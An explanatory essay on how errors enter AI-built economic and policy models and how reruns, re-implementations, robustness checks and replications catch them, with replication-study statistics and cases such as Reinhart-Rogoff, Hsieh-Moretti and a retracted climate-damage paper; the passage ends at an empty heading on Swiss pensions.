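# Catching Errors in AI-Built Economic and Policy Models Before They Are Used in Public Debate

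## How an AI-built model reaches a policy debate, and where it can be wrong

A quantitative model combines data, assumptions and code to answer a policy question with numbers. It may be a regression (a statistical estimate of how one quantity moves with another), a simulation or a spreadsheet. Governments use such models to estimate what a proposal would cost before adopting it, and researchers use them afterwards to judge whether it worked. Most of a model's results stay in its tables, but people repeat one figure, called the headline number, in speeches and news stories.

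Until recently, anyone who wanted a new headline number needed a trained economist and, often, several months. An AI assistant, meaning a language model that writes and runs analysis code on request, can now do much of that work in hours. When it works through many steps alone, people call it an agent. The person using it may be an economist or a non-expert user, meaning someone, such as a councillor or journalist, who could not have written the analysis or checked its code.

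### From a question to a quoted sentence

*Already Being Built* (Wallsten, 2026) examines how much of the new broadband in subsidized rural areas of the United States was caused by the subsidies. It covers six public programs, and AI agents did most of the technical work. Scott Wallsten is an economist and president of the Technology Policy Institute, a research organization. One of the six programs, the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund, awarded $9.2 billion in a 2020 auction, and the headline number for that program is easy to trace.

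The data come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which records what service each home or business can buy. Wallsten counts a location as served if it can get at least 100 megabits per second down and 20 up from a wired or licensed wireless provider. In June 2022, 21 of every 100 subsidized locations met that standard. By December 2025, another 49 did and 30 still did not.

Some of those 49 would have gained service without the money, and the model needs an assumption about how many. Wallsten looks at areas where the auction winner later withdrew or the FCC rejected it. Service there rose by 30 points with no subsidy from the fund. He assumes that service in the subsidized areas would have grown at the same pace without the fund's money, which nobody can observe.

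The code then sorts the areas into matched groups, compares subsidized with unsubsidized areas inside each group, and weights the groups by their number of subsidized locations. That gives an effect of 17 points, a little less than the 19 from plain subtraction. So of the 49 locations that gained service, 17 gained it because of the subsidy and 32 would have had it by the end of 2025 anyway.

Wallsten then converts the effect into time by measuring, for each level of coverage, how much sooner the subsidized areas reached it than they would have otherwise. The average gain across all subsidized locations is 0.32 years. The public has paid $610 per location so far, so one year of earlier service at one location has cost about $1,900 ($610 divided by 0.32). A legislator would quote a sentence from the report's summary, which readers see before any of this. There, Wallsten writes that most of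 the money went to "service that was coming anyway" and that the public got it sooner.

### Five places where an error can enter

Errors can enter this chain at five points: the data, the code, a formula or parameter, the choice of method, and the written summary. An error at any of these points matters if it changes the headline number enough to change the claim based on it.

The cost of another program in Wallsten's study, the Capital Projects Fund, depends on which official source is used to count the locations it paid for. On the Treasury's figures, a year of earlier service cost $7,100 per location. The FCC's funding map lists only about 60 percent as many locations, which raises the cost to $11,600. Wallsten reports both figures, but a user whose assistant used one source without mentioning the other would have no sign that the cost was in dispute.

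A coding error occurs when code does something other than what its author intended or the text describes. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports on teams of researchers who re-examined the data and code of 110 published articles. The serious errors they found included large numbers of duplicated observations and a main treatment variable that was mislabeled for many or all observations. In a study of subsidies, code with a mislabeled treatment variable would treat unsubsidized areas as subsidized, but it would still run and produce a normal-looking table.

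The best-known recent parameter error is in the formula behind the tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. One term in the formula is how much a tariff raises the price of a good as it enters the country, and the administration set it at 0.25. Economists at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, objected in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* that this value describes retail prices, which tariffs raise much less. The study that the administration cited puts the figure for import prices at 0.945. Because the term is in the denominator, the smaller value made the calculated rates almost four times too high. With the correct value and the administration's minimum rate of 10 percent, no country's rate would have exceeded 14 percent. A White House official defended the use of retail prices, but the administration's own report defines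 the term by import prices, as AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* points out. Brent Neiman, who co-wrote the cited study, confirmed the critique.

A model can be wrong even when every line of code is correct, because the analyst chose the wrong method. Comparing the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund's areas only with their own past would have given an estimate of 49 points instead of 17. The choice of outcome matters as much. For a New York State program, Wallsten reports that a year of earlier access to 100/20 service cost $18,000 per location, using a data series that begins only in 2018, after most of the awards had started. For fiber, which the state had set out to build, the cost was about $1,100.

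The last place an error can enter is the sentence that reports the figure. The public has paid $610 per location so far, but payments run for ten years and will reach $1,740. A news story that gave $610 as the program's price per home would be wrong even if everything used to calculate that figure was correct.

### Four kinds of check

Economists test published results in several ways, and they have not always used the same names for these tests. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) divides them by whether they use the original data or new data. Three of the checks below use the original data. Dreber and Johannesson call them computational, recreate and robustness reproducibility; the table uses the plainer names rerun, re-implementation and robustness check.

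| Check | What the checker does | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Runs the original code on the original data | Summary: figures that differ from the output. Code: only failures to run | Mistakes that the code repeats each time; wrong data, parameters or method |
| Re-implementation | Writes new code from the description of the method, without seeing the original code, and compares results | Code; data preparation, if the checker starts from the raw files; formulas that differ between code and text | A wrong parameter or method that is already in the description |
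| Robustness check | Repeats the analysis with a different but reasonable method, sample or variable | Method; parameters and data sources, if the checker varies them | Coding errors that all the versions share |
| Replication with new data | Tests the same claim on data that the original did not use | Oddities of the original data; method, if the design changes too | Code and parameters carried over from the original |

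A rerun is a weaker check than it sounds. Brodeur and colleagues stress that even if a team reproduces every table exactly, the tables may still contain coding errors. For example, if the original data file held each observation twice, the rerun will also count each one twice.

The tariff formula would have passed a rerun. It would also have passed a re-implementation, because a second programmer would have copied the value of 0.25 from the official description. A robustness check with other values would have shown how strongly the rates depended on that term, but someone had to read the cited study to learn which value was right.

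Replication with new data is the hardest of the four to interpret. Dreber and Johannesson point out that a new sample almost never comes from the same population at the same time, so a different result may reflect a real difference between populations or periods rather than a mistake. The table also offers little help with the wording of the summary. A rerun will expose a mistyped figure, but only a person or program that compares the sentence with the table will notice that $610 is a payment to date.

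### Economists already work this way

Wallsten (2026) describes in *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* how he produced the broadband report. A project of that size would once have taken him a year with a research assistant, but this one took about two weeks without one. In a later essay, he put the cost of the AI at a few hundred dollars. Anthropic's Claude, working as an agent, gathered the data, programmed and ran the analysis, made the tables and drafted the text. Wallsten chose the questions, the designs and the comparison groups. He reviewed the results and design choices at each step and read "some but not all of the code".

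Wallsten then had a second system, OpenAI's Codex, write its own code and estimate every family of regressions again. Of the 563 numbers in the tables, 561 matched, and the other two differed because of rounding errors in converting coefficients to percentages. The re-implementation was thorough, but Codex started from data the project had already assembled, so a mistake in assembling the data could have affected both sets of results. That is presumably why Wallsten also had Codex check substantial parts of the data construction against the written methods. The 561 matches are good evidence that the regression code is correct, but they don't test whether the rejected and withdrawn auction winners make a fair comparison. Readers have to rely on Wallsten's judgment for that.

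Other researchers report similar savings. In *The 100x Research Institution*, one researcher says Claude took under an hour and about ten dollars to replicate and extend a study of voting by mail that had originally taken months.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, made the claim that drew most attention. The council has a staff of about 35 and supplies the president with economic analysis. In October 2026 Furman told the journalist Neil Irwin that if he ran it today, he would rely on AI over staff economists for much of that analysis. Choosing between 20 staff members with present or future doctorates and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems" (Irwin 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*). He would still want people to attend meetings and talk to Congress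 and the press, but he called that a fraction of the council's work.

*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) includes replies from three economists who have worked in government. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said that its work is highly bespoke because a White House wants to know how a jobs report fits its agenda and the president's trip that day. He doubts that AI will ever read a room well. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, pointed out that Furman's staff went on to found a budget research center, run economic policy at the Treasury and serve in later administrations. "No model does that," she said. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term and is now chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, had built AI tools at two federal offices. Research there became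 better and faster, demand for it rose, and the offices needed more economists.

Furman returned to the subject on November 1 in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). He regretted choosing such a provocative example, but he stood by his point and went further, saying that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did when he ran it.

The three replies concern political judgment, training and the demand for economists, and none disputes the accuracy of the numbers. Furman did address accuracy, telling Irwin that AI analysis is more reliable on facts than any human's "if done properly", with other agents checking the facts. Someone who types a question into a chat window has no such agents. Fact-checking can also confirm that a figure matches its source without catching a poor comparison group. Furman (2026) warns readers of *AI-Generated Economics Papers* that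 the papers, which his own system writes unattended from a short prompt, are not verified and may contain mistakes.

### When the person asking cannot read the code

In ordinary research, the first check on a model is its author's understanding of it. A researcher who has built a data file by hand is likely to notice if it has twice as many rows as there are counties. One who knows rural broadband has a rough idea of how fast companies were building anyway, and will recheck the code if the estimated effect is very large. Journal procedures include little of this checking because it happens before anyone else sees the work.

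Wallsten gave up part of that check when he left some of the code unread, but he still checked the design, which he considers the scarcer skill. In *AI Can Produce Research. Who Will Produce Researchers?* (2026), he writes that someone still has to recognize "when a persuasive result rests on a misleading comparison". A non-expert user can check neither the code nor the design. If the assistant chooses the comparison, writes the code, picks the number and drafts the sentence reporting it, nobody involved has an independent idea of what the answer should look like.

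The economist Joshua Gans describes putting himself in roughly that position in *Reflections on Vibe Researching*. He gave ChatGPT a single prompt on a technical problem in econometrics and had an entire paper 19 minutes later, but he had no idea whether it was nonsense. He then asked a second model, Google's Gemini, to assess it. Gemini's review described the paper as scientifically coherent and probably publishable if someone carried it out. Gans was still unsure and left it to others to work out.

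Gans could do more within his own field, but errors still got past him. He had spent a year writing papers quickly with AI and checking the mathematics carefully, yet some of the papers he sent to journals made incomplete claims about equilibria. At least one referee always noticed, but rarely more than one. He also lost days to results he wrongly believed he had. Gans was using 2025 models, and stronger ones have followed. A stronger model will make fewer mistakes, but it does not make it easier for readers to tell which results are wrong.

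When the user is not an expert, the missing check has to come from somewhere else, and whoever publishes the number has to make sure it does. Suppose a councillor asks an assistant whether the rural fund worked and is told that coverage rose by 49 points. The figure is correct, and rerunning the code would reproduce it. But 32 of those points would have come without the fund, and the councillor won't learn this unless they think to ask what happened in similar places that got no money.

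## How often published economic models contain errors, and how many are in the code

Several groups have checked large numbers of economics articles for mistakes, using the data and code posted with them. One group found coding errors in 26 of 110 papers from leading journals, or about 24%. Some of those errors did not change the findings. A consequential error is one big enough to change the claim based on the headline number, and it can be in the code or elsewhere.

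None of these studies reports what fraction of consequential errors are in the code. Some researchers read the code and count coding errors, while others rerun it and count numbers that don't match the published ones. Calculating the fraction would also require counting the wrong parameters and unfair comparisons in the same papers. The evidence does give a minimum for how often good journals publish coding errors, and some limits on how many of those errors change a conclusion.

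### How researchers chose and checked the 110 papers

The count of 26 comes from *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. The economist Abel Brodeur led the project for the Institute for Replication, which recruits researchers to re-examine newly published work. The sample has 79 economics papers and 31 political science papers, all from 2022 or 2023. They appeared in twelve journals that require authors to post a replication package, meaning the data, code and instructions needed to reproduce the published numbers.

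Most of the checking began at "replication games", one-day events where small teams of researchers from the same subfield each check a paper. About three weeks beforehand, the institute sent each team a list of around five papers to choose from. The games produced 83 of the 110 reports, and the institute's editorial board found people to write the other 27. Teams kept working after the event, for an average of 13 active days per paper. About 8 percent of teams spent more than 100 days, usually because they had found a serious problem and had to go back and forth with the original authors.

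A team that picks a paper because it looks wrong will find more errors than one that picks at random, but few teams here seem to have done that. Only 3.6 percent said they chose a paper because they doubted its results, while 45 percent mentioned its methods and 36 percent mentioned the journal. About a quarter mentioned how long the work would take, and this may have led them to favor papers with short code and tidy data.

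The sample leans toward papers that use public data, and Brodeur and colleagues report that it has too few papers in finance and international economics. Tariff models belong to international economics, so the study is a weaker guide to them than to evaluations of health or education programs, for example.

### What the reruns showed

Each team reran a paper's code on its data and scored the result on a ten-point scale. A paper got a 10 if the package contained everything from the raw data onward and the code produced the published numbers. It got a 5 if the code produced those numbers from a cleaned data file but the raw data were missing. Teams fixed file paths and installed missing software without marking the paper down. Just over 85 percent of the papers scored a 10 or a 5, and Brodeur and colleagues count them as reproducible. In the rest, part of the data or code was missing, or the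 code stopped running or gave different numbers.

One reason for the high rate is that someone had usually already rerun the code. Most of these journals have a data editor, whose team runs the submitted code and data and compares the output with the article. Only 18 of the 110 papers came from the three journals that do no such check: the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *American Political Science Review*. But the data editors' teams "do not look for coding errors or run robustness checks", according to Brodeur and colleagues.

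Older studies, which people still quote, found much lower rates, but they cover a period when many authors posted no replication materials. Brodeur and colleagues traced the change by drawing ten empirical articles at random per journal and year. In 2014, 59 percent of the articles came with a replication package (73 percent in economics and 23 percent in political science). From 2021 to 2023, the overall share was close to 90 percent. At journals that hired a data editor during this period, much of the improvement came within a year of the hire.

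The paper also cites a more recent check of nearly 500 articles in the journal *Management Science*. More than 95 percent of them could be reproduced once the checkers had the data and software they needed, which is even better than the paper's own result. So for recent papers in leading journals, the old complaint that results can't be reproduced is mostly out of date.

### What the teams found in the code

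Code can rerun successfully and still be wrong, so the teams also looked for coding mistakes and places where the code did something different from what the article described. They counted only errors that could have affected a claim, ignoring trivial faults such as a missing software package, and found at least one in 26 papers. The table gives Brodeur and colleagues' count for each kind of error, with an invented example of how it might appear in a study of broadband subsidies.

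| Where the error was | Papers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Control variables (characteristics the analyst holds constant) | 10 | Income is in dollars for some counties and in thousands of dollars for others |
| Sample or observations | 8 | Each county appears twice in the file |
| Main independent variable (the cause under study) | 5 | The code marks some unsubsidized areas as subsidized |
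| Dependent variable (the outcome) | 4 | The code counts satellite service as coverage, though the text excludes it |
| Estimation | 2 | The text describes a matched comparison, but the code runs an unmatched one |
| Inference (how uncertain the estimate is) | 2 | The code treats neighboring areas as unrelated, so the margin of error is too small |
| Other | 5 | |

The rows add up to 36 because some papers had more than one kind of error. Errors in control variables are the most common, and they are often fairly harmless. If a regression holds ten characteristics constant and the code gets one of them wrong, the estimate may barely move. An error in the main independent variable is more dangerous because it puts places in the wrong group, and the comparison depends on those groups.

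Brodeur and colleagues call several of the errors major. Besides the duplicated observations and mislabeled treatment variables, they mention code that used a different estimator from the one the article reported, and a difference-in-differences regression with missing terms. Missing terms are easy to overlook and can make the results badly wrong.

A difference-in-differences regression measures a policy's effect as the change in the places that got the policy minus the change in the places that did not. Suppose coverage rose from 30 to 50 percent in subsidized areas and from 10 to 25 percent elsewhere. The changes are 20 and 15 points, so the estimated effect is 5 points. In the code, the analyst would write something like this:

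coverage = a + b × subsidized + c × after + d × (subsidized × after)

Here "subsidized" and "after" are each 1 or 0, and d is the effect. If the analyst leaves out the term b × subsidized, the regression no longer accounts for the subsidized areas having started ahead. With equal numbers of areas in the two groups, d comes out as 25, the gap between 50 and 25 at the end.

Few of the 26 papers are likely to be false alarms. The institute sent each report to the original authors before releasing it, and about 95 percent of those it contacted replied. After these exchanges, Brodeur and colleagues recorded no remaining disagreement about whether a coding error existed, although authors and checkers sometimes disagreed about how much it mattered.

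Coding errors were more common in economics (26 percent of papers) than in political science (16 percent). The study suggests this may be because economists' packages contain more lines of code. The gap could also be chance, since only five political science papers had errors. The overall rate is uncertain too. Even if the 110 papers were a random sample, finding errors in 26 of them would be consistent with a true rate from about 17 to 32 percent.

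### Why a quarter is probably too low

Brodeur and colleagues say their figure probably understates the problem, because the teams may have missed errors and many packages leave out the raw data or the code that cleaned it.

The missing raw data may be the bigger problem. Economists usually merge files, drop incomplete records and define new variables before they analyze data, and they can make a mistake at any of these steps. Suppose an analyst merges a file of county incomes with a file of subsidies and loses a third of the counties because the two files spell their names differently. If the package contains only the merged file, those counties are already missing when the checker opens it, and the checker may find no mistake in the later steps. The article gives two figures for the share of packages with both raw data and the code to clean it, about 30 percent and about 45 percent. By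 either figure, more than half of the packages lacked the raw data, the cleaning code or both, so the checkers could not see all of this work.

The teams' skill also mattered. About half of the checkers were graduate students, and on average the checkers had three years of experience since the doctorate, compared with eleven for the original authors. Most rated themselves good programmers, but only about 10 percent called themselves experts. The project's analysts found that teams with more coding experience reported fewer results that held up in robustness checks. Experienced programmers may well find more coding errors too, so a more experienced group might have raised the count above 26.

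The choice of journals also matters, because all twelve require authors to share data and code, and most check the package. At other journals, outsiders often have nothing to check. Brodeur went through 75 papers from 2022 in the *Journal of Development Economics*, which also has a mandatory sharing policy. Fourteen linked to a package, and another 13 relied on confidential data. Forty-seven had either no package or only an offer to send the files on request. He requested packages for those 47 papers and received seven.

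Nobody knows how often unposted code contains errors. I would guess the rate is higher than in posted code, because authors have more reason to tidy their code when they expect a data editor to run it.

### How many of the errors change a conclusion

The share of papers with a consequential error would be more useful for a public debate, but the article by Brodeur and colleagues doesn't give it. Their total of 26 papers includes both minor and major errors, with no separate count of the major ones. That total is probably lower than the number of papers with coding errors and higher than the number whose conclusions those errors overturned.

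Other evidence suggests that most of the errors were not consequential. When teams rewrote a paper's analysis, usually in different software, 3 of 23 attempts gave results different enough to affect a claim. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a review by *The Economist* and the firm Refine that found a grave error in one in ten papers accepted by five top journals. If that rate applied to the 110 papers and covered errors of every kind, about 11 would have a grave error, less than half the number with a coding error. The comparison is rough because the two samples come from different years and the reviewers may have defined "grave" differently.

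Even an exact count of consequential coding errors would not show what fraction of all consequential errors they make up. Suppose that 6 of the 26 papers had a coding error that overturned the main claim. If another 6 papers in the sample failed because of bad data, a wrong parameter or a poor method, coding errors would account for half of the failures. If the number were 24 instead, they would account for a fifth. The Institute for Replication's teams did not count these non-coding failures, so the data are consistent with either fraction.

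Some errors are also hard to count because checkers and authors may disagree about whether they are errors. They can usually agree that a file contains each county twice, but are less likely to agree that a comparison group was unfair. A result that changes under a different reasonable method isn't necessarily an error. Parameters fall in between, since a checker can look up the source of a number but may have to judge whether it suits the model.

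To find the fraction, researchers would need a common list of error types. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) provides one for policy evaluations, the CRED codebook, and uses it to test how well AI systems detect errors. Checkers could apply a similar list to a random sample of published papers, correct one error at a time, and record whether the headline number moved enough to change the claim.

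### What AI reruns of thousands of papers add

The teams spent about 1,400 working days on the 110 papers, or 13 days each. AI systems can rerun far more papers, and the largest effort so far covers forty times as many.

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, downloaded all 4,452 replication packages they could find for articles published since 2000 in the five highest-ranked general economics journals. A language model tried to reproduce the original calculations in each package and checked the results against the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78 percent).

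This result doesn't necessarily contradict the study in which 85 percent of papers passed a rerun, because the two groups counted different things. The Institute for Replication's teams scored only the claims they had chosen to investigate, in recent papers, most of which a data editor had already seen. Schwartz and colleagues include appendices and cover years when few journals checked anything. They also count any article with even one discrepancy, and economics articles contain many numbers.

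*Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) counts individual estimates instead of articles. It used an AI agent to find the data and code behind estimates in journals such as *Management Science* and *Marketing Science*. Of 301 estimates with a printed value, the original code reproduced 279 exactly, or 93 percent. If the 7 percent that didn't match were spread at random, an article with 20 such estimates would have a 78 percent chance of containing at least one mismatch. This equals the other study's 78 percent only by coincidence, since the journals differ and mismatches tend to cluster in particular papers. Still, a small mismatch rate per estimate can leave most articles with at least one mismatch.

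It is also hard to tell from a discrepancy alone what caused it. The authors may have mistyped a figure or posted a later version of their code, the software may have changed since they ran it, or the language model may have misread the instructions. Brodeur and colleagues found copying and rounding errors in 13 of the 110 papers they examined, and these usually didn't affect the conclusions. A mismatch in one appendix table counts toward the 3,460 just as a wrong headline number does, so the total doesn't show that most published economics is wrong.

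The total will also change. Schwartz and colleagues say the work is ongoing and that they improve the workflow as they learn from individual cases. They have finished most of the computing for numbers in the articles themselves, but less of it for the appendices.

Some reruns fail before producing a number to compare. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built an AI workflow that fetches a paper's files, runs the code and matches the output to the printed regression tables. It succeeded on 87 percent of 92 political science studies that use instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from correlation. Xu and Yang attribute the failures to incomplete replication materials. Such a failure shows that outsiders can't check the paper, which is a good reason for caution about its headline number, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong.

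The table compares the counts. None of the methods would reliably catch a wrong parameter or a poor comparison group if the article describes it accurately.

| Study | Count | Out of | Errors the method can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, reruns | Just over 85 percent reproduced | 110 papers | Missing files, code that fails, printed numbers that differ from the output | Coding errors that give the same wrong number every time |
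| Brodeur and colleagues, coding errors | 26 with at least one | 110 papers | Mistakes in the posted code, and differences between the code and the text | Mistakes in data cleaning that the package leaves out |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 3,460 flagged | 4,452 packages | Mismatches between the package and the article or appendix | Mistakes that the package and the article share |
| *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* | 279 reproduced exactly | 301 estimates | Printed estimates that differ from the output | Coding errors behind estimates that match |
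| Xu and Yang | 87 percent reproduced | 92 studies | Incomplete packages, and estimates that differ from the output | Coding errors behind estimates that match |

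## How errors that affected policy arguments were found

Most of the errors counted so far never reached a political argument. A few did, and four of these are documented from publication to correction. They concern public debt, housing rules, climate damage and Swiss pensions.

### Public debt and economic growth

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt". They sorted annual data from 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009 into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP. Growth averaged between 2.8 and 4.1 percent a year in the three lower groups and −0.1 percent in the top group, where debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP.

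Governments were then arguing over whether to cut spending after the financial crisis. Paul Ryan's budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2013, cited the paper as its only evidence on the consequences of high debt. George Osborne, the British finance minister, often cited the work too.

Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, calculated that the correct average was 2.2 percent. The three economists, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, first tried and failed to recreate the result from the data that Reinhart and Rogoff had posted. They then asked for the working spreadsheet, received it on April 4, 2013, and posted their critique on April 15. The number had gone uncorrected for three years. It might have been corrected sooner if Reinhart had answered the economist Dean Baker, who asked her for the data in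 2010. Rogoff (2013), in a later addendum to *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, acknowledges that she didn't reply because she found Baker's email insulting.

People remember this as the spreadsheet error. One formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, so it left out the first five countries alphabetically: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. In the top debt group, the error removed only Belgium, which had grown at 2.6 percent. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90 percent in those years, and the analysis had already left out the high-debt years of Australia and Canada.

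Two other choices mattered more. Reinhart and Rogoff left out some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They also weighted each country equally in the average, however many years it had spent in the group. Britain's 19 years of high debt, with average growth of 2.4 percent, counted as much as New Zealand's single remaining year, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6 percent. With its four missing years restored, New Zealand's average growth would have been 2.6 percent. Because only seven countries were left in the group, using the 1951 figure instead lowered the overall average by about 1.5 points.

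The exclusions and the weights reinforce each other, so the size of each effect depends on which other problems have been corrected. Herndon and colleagues report the average for every combination of the three problems, so the gap can be divided among them. The last column below averages each problem's effect over the six possible orders of introducing them.

| Source of the gap | Fall in growth if it is the only problem | Rise in growth if it is the only one fixed | Average over all orders |
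|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet range | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Excluded years | 0.3 points | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |
| One vote per country | 0.3 points | 1.7 points | 1.0 points |

A mistake in copying New Zealand's figure from one sheet to another accounts for the remaining 0.1 points of the 2.3-point gap. By this count, the more famous error accounts for about a seventh of the gap.

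In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) accepted the range error and found that fixing it raised the average to 0.3 percent. They then restored New Zealand's data for 1948 and 1949, which raised it to 1.0 percent. They call this a coding correction too, because their summary table had listed those years as included. If they are right, coding errors explain nearly half of the gap between their original average and their critics' figure. Finally, they replaced New Zealand's growth figures with another historical series, which dates a boom and bust a year later. This raised the average to 2.0 percent, within 0.2 points of their critics' figure, with the weights unchanged.

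Rogoff defends those weights as normal practice in international finance. Successive years in one country tend to resemble each other, so 19 British years don't provide 19 times as much information as one year elsewhere. His critics concede that one could argue this, but point out that the 2010 paper didn't. He also objects that they singled out the worst of four estimates. The paper's median for the top group was 1.6 percent, and he says the median was always the preferred figure.

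The corrected averages still show slower growth at high debt, with 2.2 percent in the top group against 3.2 percent in the group below. Reinhart and Rogoff made that point in their first reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*. The averages no longer show the sudden collapse at 90 percent that had made the paper useful to people who wanted a limit on borrowing.

### Housing rules and national output

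*Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation* (Hsieh and Moretti, 2019) estimated that restrictions on new housing in the most productive US cities lowered the country's growth by 36 percent between 1964 and 2009. If New York, San Francisco and San Jose had had the housing rules of the median city, GDP in 2009 would have been 3.7 percent higher, or 8.9 percent higher if workers could move without friction. In a passage for the public, quoted in Planetizen's *How Overly Restrictive Land Use Regulations Hurt the Nation's Economy*, Hsieh and Moretti rounded the gain up to 9 percent, worth $6,775 a year to the average worker.

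Bryan Caplan, an economist who favors looser rules, found the first mistakes in 2021 with nothing but the printed text. The article gave annual growth of 0.795 percent and said the change would raise that rate by 36.3 percent, to about 1.084 percent. Over 45 years, the gain compounds:

(1.01084 ÷ 1.00795)^45 ≈ 1.14

GDP would therefore have been 14 percent higher, and the same calculation changes the 8.9 percent to 36 percent. Hsieh and Moretti confirmed this by email, Caplan reports in *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation* on Bet On It. Hsieh explained that they had inconsistently made the text changes referees asked for. The correction made the case against housing rules look much stronger.

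Two years later Brian Greaney, of the University of Washington, ran the code. In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation: Comment* (2026), he reports that when he tried to reproduce the 3.7 percent gain, the model showed output falling. The difference came from errors in Hsieh and Moretti's program. According to Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), there were two errors, in code that the journal had required them to post.

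Nobody believes that letting productive cities build more homes makes a country poorer. The odd result pointed to a deeper fault, in the equation for housing costs:

rent = base rent × (number of workers)^γ

The exponent γ is larger where building is harder, so an influx of workers raises rents faster there. Takahashi (2025), in lecture notes also called *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, shows that letting the exponent differ between cities wrongly makes the model's results depend on the unit used to count workers. Counting workers in thousands instead of individually changes rents by a different factor in each city, so people in the model move even though only the unit has changed.

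Suppose a city has 5 percent of the country's workers, and looser rules cut γ from 0.8 to 0.4. Hsieh and Moretti set the total population to 1, so the city has 0.05 workers. That number raised to the power γ rises from 0.09 to 0.30, which means that loosening the rules more than triples the rent, and workers leave. If the modeler instead counts the same workers as 5 million people, the reform divides the rent by almost 500. With the population set to 1, a program with no coding errors can therefore predict that deregulation lowers output. The coding errors had hidden this problem by producing a believable answer.

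Greaney rewrote the equation so that rents depend on the ratio of a city's population to its 1970 population, which is the same in any unit. Output now rises, but by only 0.02 percent, less than a hundredth of the published figure.

This time Hsieh did not concede. He let Caplan publish his hostile referee report in Bet On It's *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*, and argued that Greaney's critique ignores economy-wide effects that make the unit irrelevant. Greaney posted a rejoinder, and in 2026 the journal that had published the original article printed Greaney's comment, seven years after the article and eleven after its first draft.

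Neither his 0.02 percent nor the earlier 3.7 percent is a measurement of the real economy. In this model, cities don't become more productive as they grow, though many economists think they do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Controversy Over an Important Article Finding Large Negative Effects of Zoning* points to work by Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga that finds large costs from zoning without relying on the disputed equation. Someone who had quoted Hsieh and Moretti would have to drop their number but could still argue that zoning has large costs.

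### Climate damage and one country's accounts

The errors in the housing paper were in its code and equations. In the next case, the program worked as intended, but the problem started in the data.

*The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) compared weather and income in more than 1,600 regions over 40 years. It projected that world income would be 19 percent lower within 26 years than it would have been without climate change, regardless of emissions in the meantime. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025) gives the projected loss as $38 trillion a year by 2049. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, used the results in the scenarios it offers banks for judging climate risk.

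*Nature* published the paper in April 2024 and two critiques of it in August 2025. One critique, *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, 2025), traced much of the projected damage to errors in Uzbekistan's economic records for the late 1990s. Without the faulty data, the projected loss of world output in 2100 under high emissions fell from about 62 percent to about 23 percent. Pielke, a critic of the study, adds in *Too Big to Fail* that the remaining loss was no longer statistically different from zero at any point in the century.

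A small economy can have this much influence because a regression does not weight regions by the size of their economies unless the analyst chooses to. The regression fits the line that minimizes the sum of the squared distances to the data points, so a point ten times as far from the line as another adds a hundred times as much to the total. If a region's recorded income collapses and recovers because of a bookkeeping change, and the weather was also unusual in those years, the line tilts toward those points. The analyst then uses that line to make projections for every other country.

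Rerunning the code would have produced 19 percent again. A simple robustness check, recalculating the result with one country left out at a time, exposes the problem. For most countries, the omission should hardly change the result.

In the second critique, *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, Schötz (2025) argued that the study had understated its uncertainty. Neighboring regions share weather and business cycles, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand unrelated regions would. Christof Schötz was affiliated with the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where the study's three researchers also worked.

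Greg Hopper, a researcher at a lobby group for large banks, may have raised concerns earlier. According to AEI, he says he sent his own critique to the lead author and the editors and offered to write a formal comment. His employer had an interest in milder scenarios, which may be a reason to read such a critique carefully but isn't a reason to ignore it.

The authors told Retraction Watch that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". After they corrected the Uzbek data and changed the method, their estimate of the loss by mid-century fell from 19 percent to 17. *Nature* decided that the changes went beyond a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025, to submit a new version. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that most journals would have accepted a correction for a two-point change, and attributes the retraction to the result's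 dependence on a single small economy.

More changed than the two-point difference in the central estimate. According to the journal's retraction note, the likely range for mid-century widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. The critics had corrected the data and kept the original method, while the revision changed both. The 17 percent therefore shows that a different model gives a similar central estimate, not that the Uzbek error was harmless. The new referees would have to judge whether that model was better.

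### Swiss pension spending

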